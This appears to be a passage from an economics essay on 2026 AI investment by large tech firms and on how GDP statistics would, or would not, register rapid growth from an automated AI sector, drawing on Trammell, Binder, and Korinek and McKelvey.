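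The table gives third-quarter 2026 figures in billions of dollars. They come from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, an Israeli news report, and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. *Free cash flow* is the cash a company has left from its business after paying for investment.

| Company | Investment | Cloud revenue | Yearly growth of cloud revenue | Free cash flow |
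|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | 46 | 39% | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | Over 50 | 30.7 | 103% | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 33.2 | 48% | 18.6 |
| Meta | 35 | None reported | – | −2.1 |

Cloud revenue rose 55% from a year earlier to about $110 billion, while investment by the four companies rose 83% to $207 billion. The cloud figure overstates revenue from AI, because much of it comes from ordinary computing that has little to do with AI. Some cloud customers are also AI developers who pay with their investors' money. The latest press figures for revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known developers, come from unnamed sources, so they are weak evidence of how much final customers pay.

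A data centre has several years to pay for itself. The three companies that sell cloud computing plan to invest about $590 billion this year. If the equipment stays useful for five years, they need to recover about $118 billion a year. Their cloud revenue is now about $157 billion a year higher than it was a year ago. That increase would cover that annual cost, but it also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest. On these numbers, the investment looks risky but not obviously foolish.

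The companies can no longer pay for much more of it themselves. In the first nine months of 2026, the four invested $496.7 billion and earned $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a report on the Turkish site hisse.net. A year earlier, their operations brought in $144 billion more than they invested. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025.

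Lenders are covering more of the cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that investment by the large cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they bring in. Shareholders are already nervous. The companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after the latest results, even though *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) interprets those results as a sign of strong demand for AI.

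Investors are in effect betting that the sector's customers will grow faster. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment*, the economist Jessica Wachter says that for the spending to make sense, it would take about five additional percentage points of growth by 2030, assuming no further investment booms. With further booms, the growth needed would be comparable to that of the Asian economic miracle or the Industrial Revolution, which she says would be very unusual for a developed economy.

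### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money comes from companies that will get it back as sales. Finance.ua reports that Meta, for example, plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Such arrangements are common in other industries. Carmakers, for instance, lend money to their customers.

Suppose a chipmaker lends 10 to a data-centre company, which uses it to buy chips that cost 4 to make. The chipmaker reports sales of 10 and a profit of 6, although it has received only its own money back and a promise of repayment. If the data-centre company never finds enough customers to repay any of the loan, the profit disappears and the chipmaker loses the 4 it spent on production. Its sales are therefore weak evidence of demand for computing from outside the sector.

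The arrangement also resembles a small version of the fast-automating sector, since the industries involved buy from one another and use the proceeds to expand. But today's chipmakers have to pay engineers, builders and outside suppliers, who won't accept shares in the sector as their only payment. The sector must eventually earn that money from customers or keep finding new investors. The less it needs to buy from outsiders, the longer it can expand without selling much to them.

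### Mines, oil fields and foreign buyers

In *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958), the economist Albert Hirschman described how an industry's growth spreads to others through *linkages*. Backward linkages connect an industry to its suppliers, and forward linkages connect it to the industries that use its products. A steel mill has strong linkages in both directions because it buys coal and transport and sells to builders and carmakers. An offshore oil platform may have hardly any linkages to the local economy, because its equipment arrives from abroad, tankers take the oil away, and few local people work on it. Economists call such an operation an *enclave*.

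An enclave can still greatly increase total growth. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022, about three years after offshore oil production began, and nearly all of the oil went abroad. This growth was explosive by the usual threshold, and it didn't depend on the country's farms and shops adopting new technology. Guyana could sell so much oil with little effect on the price because it supplied a small part of a huge world market. Its growth resembles the earlier example in which a sector expands at constant relative prices and quickly comes to dominate total output.

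An enclave is vulnerable because it depends on foreign buyers. Equatorial Guinea's economy grew extremely fast after oil companies began production there in the 1990s, but it shrank for years after 2014 as oil prices and production fell.

A data centre in a rural county is much like an enclave, because it brings in chips from elsewhere, employs few people and sends its output away by cable. An automated sector in a small country could also live on exports, and would hardly need slow local industries as customers. This can't work for every country at once, because the world has no foreign buyers. A sector large by world standards would have to lower its prices to sell more to the lagging industries, or sell to its owners, to governments and to itself. Unlike an oil field, it could use its own products to expand.

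Households might have little say in which of these happened. Binder compares a fully automated state to a petrostate, where rulers funded by oil revenue can ignore their people. If governments did not need citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, people without capital or wages could buy the sector's products only if those in control chose to share the income. The sector could keep growing even if they did not share it.

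## Would official GDP figures show the acceleration?

Official GDP would include the robots, data centres and power plants that the fast sector builds for itself, because they count as investment. The chips inside them are intermediate goods, so they don't count a second time.

Statisticians also subtract imports, since GDP measures only what a country produces itself. Suppose a company spends 100 on a new data centre, including 60 on imported servers. Investment rises by 100 and imports by 60, so GDP rises by 40. The subtraction only cancels the 60 already counted in investment, so the servers don't reduce GDP.

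Once the data centre is running, how its services count towards GDP depends on who buys them. As Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a household's ChatGPT subscription is consumption, an AI company that rents computers to train a new model is investing in research, and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre is an export. All of these add to GDP directly. But if a carmaker rents the same computers to run its assembly line, the rental is an intermediate good, which doesn't add to GDP directly. If the carmaker replaces some clerks with AI and makes the same cars, GDP doesn't change, although more of it goes to the AI company.

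### Replacing worn-out machines

GDP is a "gross" figure because it includes machines that merely replace old ones. If a stock of equipment grows at a rate g and wears out at a rate d, the share of new equipment that only replaces old equipment is

d / (d + g).

In the official data used in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value each year and structures lose 2% to 4%. The table uses the middle of each range and adds short-lived solar panels, which might suit a fast-growing economy.

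| | Yearly depreciation | Replacement share if the stock grows 3% a year | Replacement share if it grows 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| Equipment | 15% | 83% | 20% |
| Solar panels that last about a year | 100% | 97% | 63% |

Replacements are a small share of what a fast-growing sector buys, because most of its equipment is new. The share is larger for short-lived equipment. AI servers probably fall between the last two rows, since better chips make them obsolete quickly and heat may wear them out.

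The distortion gets worse when growth slows. If a sector with 100 units of solar panels that last one year stopped expanding, it would still have to buy about 100 units a year to replace them. All of those purchases would count in GDP without adding any capacity. Net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, would better measure how much the sector was adding.

### Old prices and new prices

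To turn spending into a measure of quantity, statisticians have to decide how much a robot counts relative to a haircut. They use prices to set these weights, so if robots keep getting cheaper, a robot's weight depends heavily on which year's prices they choose.

In the earlier example, the fast sector starts with 2% of output and grows 70% a year, while the lagging industries grow 2%. Suppose the sector's relative price falls 40% a year, so that its share of spending stays at 2%. After seven years, total output is 95% higher at the original prices but only 17% higher at the final ones. Annual growth is now above 30% at the original prices and about 3% at the final ones.

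Chain-weighting avoids having to choose one year. Statisticians calculate each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, and take the geometric mean:

growth factor = √(growth factor at old prices × growth factor at new prices).

They then multiply the yearly factors together. In the example, this gives growth of 3.1% a year, or 24% over the seven years. (The share formula gave 3.4% at the start because it uses only the old weights.)

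Going back to fixed prices wouldn't solve the problem. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Measured at the old price of juice, output would rise enormously, but most people wouldn't call this an economic explosion. Chain-weighting gives a more sensible answer because the price of juice would collapse, so the extra juice would count for little. For the same reason, it gives little weight to a sector that makes millions of very cheap robots.

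### A good that doubles while GDP grows 1.5%

An older example of Trammell's goes much further. At first there is one good, whose quantity grows 2% a year. Doubling the quantity halves the value of an additional unit. Then a breakthrough automates the good's production and makes a second good possible. An additional unit of the second good is worth the same no matter how many units people already have.

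The two goods cost the same to make at first. The breakthrough comes when people have just enough of the first good to value one more unit of either equally. From then on, they put all additional capacity into the second good. Productivity in both grows 30% a year for 14 years. By the end, people consume about 66 units of the second good for every unit of the first, so the first good accounts for 1/67 of spending.

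Now suppose productivity in making the first good starts growing 100% a year, while the second stops improving. Each time the quantity of the first good doubles, its price halves, and its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP growth is then

(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% = 1.5% a year.

This treats 100% as a continuous rate. If the quantity exactly doubled each year, the official formula would give about 1.1%. Without the second good, GDP would have grown 100% a year, although people would have been worse off.

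The example shows that GDP can miss an acceleration, but not that it would miss the start of one. GDP grows 30% a year for the first 14 years, which would be obvious in official figures. Growth falls only because the second good comes to account for nearly all spending and then stops improving. If that good had kept improving by 10% a year, GDP would have grown by more than 11% a year.

### Why the order of events matters

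Trammell's August 2026 essay generalises the problem. Chain-weighted consumption is a reliable guide to how well off people are if everyone has the same tastes and rich people divide their spending as poor people do. But tastes differ, and a billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on food than someone who is starving. When these conditions fail, two countries can end up with the same goods but different GDP growth because they got there by different routes.

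Suppose one country produces only food, and production grows 5% a year for 40 years. Its food output and its GDP are then both seven times as high. Food production grows just as fast in a second country, but that country also starts producing string quartets, which take up half of its spending and grow 1% a year. Its GDP grows about 3% a year and is only 3.3 times as high after 40 years. If the quartets then disappear, its GDP falls below even that level. The second country now has as much food as the first and nothing else, but its official GDP has grown less than half as much.

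New goods could also slow measured growth by spreading research across more products. If a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity 5% a year for one good, they might manage only 0.5% a year for each of ten. Measured growth would then be 0.5%, even if people much preferred having ten kinds of goods. Trammell also describes a world in which every book eventually becomes free to copy without limit, but people keep spending their money on new books that are still scarce. Each book's output eventually explodes, yet GDP growth stays constant.

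GDP is still useful today. Countries with higher GDP are usually better places to live, and recessions are usually bad. But Trammell argues that we can learn little from these comparisons about two possible futures with very different technologies.

### Robots without explosive GDP, and the reverse

Suppose robots make everything, including more robots. If each robot can build A robots a year and owners save a share s of output, the number of robots grows at a rate of sA. If A is 0.8 and s is one half, that rate is 40% a year. If people's tastes met the conditions above, GDP would grow just as fast. Trammell thinks A could eventually become enormous, because an octopus can produce about 250,000 offspring in a year.

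But people's tastes don't meet those conditions, so robots could make everyone much richer while GDP grew slowly. They might produce huge amounts of existing goods while inventing new ones that improved slowly but took over most spending. Or people might spend most of their income on something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the attention of other humans.

Measured GDP could also explode while people become worse off. If beaches took up most spending and held back measured growth, a government could cause this by banning beach rentals. People would then spend their money on things that robots could produce more of.

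Trammell sees about a one in three chance that some such scarcity permanently holds GDP back before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If that doesn't happen, his estimates for peak growth mostly lie between ten times and a trillion times today's rate. His overall median is a peak of about ten times today's rate, roughly the threshold for explosive growth. These are personal judgements, and the width of the range suggests that growth theory provides very little guidance.

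### Is this just cost disease again?

One critic replied that the two-good example is just cost disease. Growth would slow in the same way if people had always been able to make the second good but hadn't wanted any until they had plenty of the first, so the slowdown comes from what people want and has little to do with automation. The critic saw no particular reason for such a turning point to coincide with the arrival of advanced AI, and so considered past growth a reasonable guide.

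Trammell accepted that the arithmetic is basically the same. But people who worry about cost disease are usually thinking of work that only humans can do, such as nursing, which suggests that full automation would eliminate the problem. His example has full automation and still ends in slow growth. He also thinks the timing need not be a coincidence, because technology that automates the old goods would probably make new ones possible. Still, he said he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the direct effect of automation on growth.

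Trammell's answer seems right for a fully automated economy. It matters less when one sector grows fast while most industries lag, because ordinary cost disease is enough on its own to keep GDP growth low.

### What heavy investment would do to GDP

Most of these examples assume that people consume everything they produce. A sector that reinvests its output would mostly add to the investment part of GDP, where falling prices need not reduce the sector's share. Companies and savers often decide how much money to invest, rather than how many robots to buy. If they invest the same share of income every year and machines get cheaper, they buy more machines.

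The next table applies the official formula to an economy where the quantity of new machines grows 70% a year and everything else grows 2%. The relative price of machines falls 40% a year, so their share of spending stays constant.

| Share of spending that goes to these machines | GDP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% |
| 18% | 12% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 32% |

The second row roughly matches private investment's current share of US GDP, although much of that investment pays for housing and other things robots would not need. Even at that share, growth would be far outside normal experience. If half of all spending went to machines, GDP growth would be explosive despite the falling prices.

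Consumers might notice little of this growth. Trammell's essay defines real GDP under ideal conditions as what people could consume if they saved nothing. If we value machines by the consumer goods the same money would buy, the economy in the last row grows only 2% a year. Official GDP grows much faster because statisticians adjust investment for the prices of machines, not haircuts. A sector that reinvested heavily could therefore raise official GDP long before it raised living standards.

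GDP figures also depend on statisticians noticing that machines are getting better or cheaper. If a new robot costs the same as last year's but does twice as much work, and the price index treats the two as identical, measured investment does not include the improvement.

### Why Binder counts physical output

Binder avoids these problems by forecasting only physical output. He also considers physical output the better guide to what is at stake, because military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built, not on its price.

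Measuring total physical output normally requires choosing weights, because tons of steel and hours of computing can't be added without deciding how much each is worth. Binder's maximum growth rate doesn't depend on the weights, because every industry in the fastest-growing economy expands at the same rate. If steel, robots and electricity all double in a year, total output doubles under any weighting, and chain-weighted GDP would double too.

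Physical output and GDP differ mainly because some parts of the economy, such as services for households, grow more slowly than the maximum rate. They also differ during the transition, when machinery grows much faster than electricity. An economy that reinvested nearly everything would show explosive growth by either measure.

### A study that finds growth of over 2,000%

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates how large this difference already is for AI in the United States. The Bank of Canada published the study as a working paper, and the Peterson Institute for International Economics published it under the same title in its own series, so the two versions don't independently confirm each other. Korinek and McKelvey's shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, relies on the same estimates.

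Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. They use the power consumption of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips run, then multiply these hours by rental prices. This gives spending on AI computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, growing by over 140% a year. Because newer chips are better, the physical amount of computing grew even faster, by over 200% a year.

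They next adjust for better software, assuming that half of all computing runs AI systems for users and half goes to research and training. For the first half, they track the lowest price of text from AI systems with a given score on standard tests. That price fell about 97% a year. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell about 94%, and a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. For research and training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year.

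| | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical computing | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted output for users | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted research and training | 782% | 788% |
| Both together | 2,290% | 2,271% |

The weakest step is using test scores to measure economic value. A firm that needs an AI system only to summarise emails doesn't become 16 times as productive when the cost of running it falls from a dollar to six cents. The index also tracks the cheapest system at each level, while many customers probably stay with more expensive ones. The result is very sensitive to this step. If effective prices had fallen 75% a year instead of 94%, output for users would have grown about 870% in 2025. If they had fallen 30% a year, still unusually fast for official statistics, it would have grown about 250%.

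The equal split between the two uses of computing is also an assumption, based on anecdotal evidence. The method combines the cost of computing with the prices users pay, so it works only if AI companies' profit margins stay fairly stable.

### AI as a separate country

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP" by imagining that all AI activity takes place on an island. In 2025, the island sold $164 billion of AI services, invested $110 billion in training new AI systems, and imported about $23 billion of electricity and human labour. Subtracting the imports leaves an AI GDP of about $250 billion, or less than 1% of US GDP. AI GDP grew about 145% a year in current dollars and about 2,600% after the quality adjustment.

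In 2023 dollars, AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the whole US economy produces in a year. This figure makes little sense as a measure of the AI industry's size because, as with the ocean of orange juice, it values a huge quantity at a price nobody would now pay.

Ordinary GDP already includes most of this spending in some form, and Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) makes this point about the $250 billion. A reader of the newsletter Import AI objected more generally that GDP already adds up consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, and asked what value AI adds that these leave out. That is a good reply to the claim that GDP misses AI spending, but Korinek and McKelvey's main claim is about how much a dollar of spending buys.

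They estimate that the quality improvements could have added at most 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, if the improvements had passed directly into final goods. The 2024 figure depends heavily on the choice of weights, because AI was a tiny industry that grew 27-fold in one year. With US GDP at about $28 trillion in 2023 and $29 trillion in 2024, AI would contribute 3.9 points using 2023 weights but only 0.3 using 2024 weights. The official formula averages these to about 2.1.

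Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that such errors noticeably distort US growth today. Researchers found that similar errors involving computers and the internet were too small to explain the slowdown in productivity. But those technologies mostly helped people work, so what people could do with them limited the gains. If AI increasingly replaces workers, customers may compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. AI prices might then fall more slowly, and growth that had been largely missing from official figures could suddenly appear there.

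An opinion article in Gulf Times in July 2026 argues the opposite, that the more powerful a technology is, the faster it disappears from GDP. Its example is a cheap drug, made in automated factories, that gives everyone a century of perfect health but adds almost nothing to GDP. This is right about the drug itself, but people who no longer had to pay for other medicine would spend the money on other things, and GDP growth would depend on how fast the supply of those things grew.

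### What technology added to US growth in 2025

Carpinelli and her colleagues at the Bank of Italy measure technology's contribution to ordinary US GDP growth in two ways. In the first, they add up investment in computers, software and related equipment, and subtract imported technology. In the second, they add up the value added of American technology industries. The table gives the results in percentage points of annualised growth.

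| | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investment minus imports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value added of technology industries | 0.5 | 0.7 | – |
| Total GDP growth | −0.6 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

Technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to GDP growth in the first quarter, before subtracting imports. Companies were buying computers rapidly, but computer imports rose even faster, with many servers coming from Mexico and Vietnam. American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them.

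The spending approach gives a smaller contribution mainly because it counts only investment. If an American data centre sells computing to a foreign firm, the sale counts as an export, and if it sells an AI subscription to a household, the sale counts as consumption, so the spending approach misses both. Value added also includes what the technology industries earn from these services. Both methods leave out the work done abroad.

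Neither figure measures AI alone. More than half of the 0.7 points in the second quarter came from computer systems design, which includes a lot of ordinary programming and consulting. But official statistics may record some servers as intermediate goods instead of investment, and may miss some profits that American companies earn on chips made abroad. AI's direct contribution was probably well below one percentage point in these quarters, but it is hard to be more precise. Household consumption contributed more than technology investment in each of the three quarters, including 2.4 points in the third.

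Carpinelli and colleagues expected AI services to add about as much to GDP as the investment itself, because a data centre could pay for itself in roughly a year. A rack of AI chips cost about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rented for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at list prices. Their expectation now looks optimistic, since the past year's rise in cloud revenue at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft equals little more than a quarter of their planned investment for 2026. Part of the gap arises because some of the new equipment isn't running yet and the companies use some of it themselves, but large customers probably also pay much less than list prices.

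The spending figures end with the third quarter of 2025 and the industry figures one quarter earlier, so neither covers the much larger investments of 2026. They also exclude any productivity gains among firms that use AI.

### Figures that would reveal the sector sooner

The input-output tables that Binder uses would be the most useful statistics for studying the fast sector, but they appear far too slowly. The Census Bureau runs the underlying survey only every five years, and the detailed tables take years to prepare. A sector that doubled every year would grow 32-fold between two surveys.

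Several other figures would be available much sooner.

| Indicator | Recent figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment as a share of GDP | About 18% in the United States | Rises in any investment boom |
| Installed AI computing | US capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025 | Shows little about factories or robots |
| Number of robots | Last took six years to double worldwide | Ignores what each robot can do |
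| Electricity | The power bill for US AI computing doubled in 2025 | Total generation grows slowly at first |

Statisticians calculate the investment share from current spending, so they don't have to judge how much better this year's robot is than last year's. Even a rise from 18% to 30%, far smaller than the one in Binder's transition model, would be hard to explain as an ordinary boom if most of the increase went to machinery and power plants.

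Electricity is a poor early warning because, in the same model, it expands much more slowly than machinery and metals. Orders for machine tools would therefore show the expansion earlier. Electricity use also doesn't reflect improvements in efficiency. In 2025, US AI computing tripled while its electricity use only doubled.

Installed computing is growing fastest of the four, but that growth shows only that companies are buying chips. To tell whether the physical side is automating too, statisticians could count robots and record how many people work in each new factory. If factory output doubled every year while the number of factory workers barely changed, the sector would be doing what Binder describes, whatever GDP showed.

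Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to publish separate accounts for AI, covering spending, computing capacity and quality-adjusted output, without changing GDP itself. Agencies would need data from AI companies on their profit margins and on how they divide their computing between research and serving customers. Setting up these accounts could take a while, since the last comparable reform, which counted research as investment, took decades from proposal to adoption.

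The best indicator also depends on what we want to know. Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how quickly an economy is using up natural resources. For how well off people are, he prefers a measure that combines interest rates with the value people place on staying alive. He grants that GDP growth might still be a reasonable guide to how quickly life seems to be changing, if people pay attention to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.
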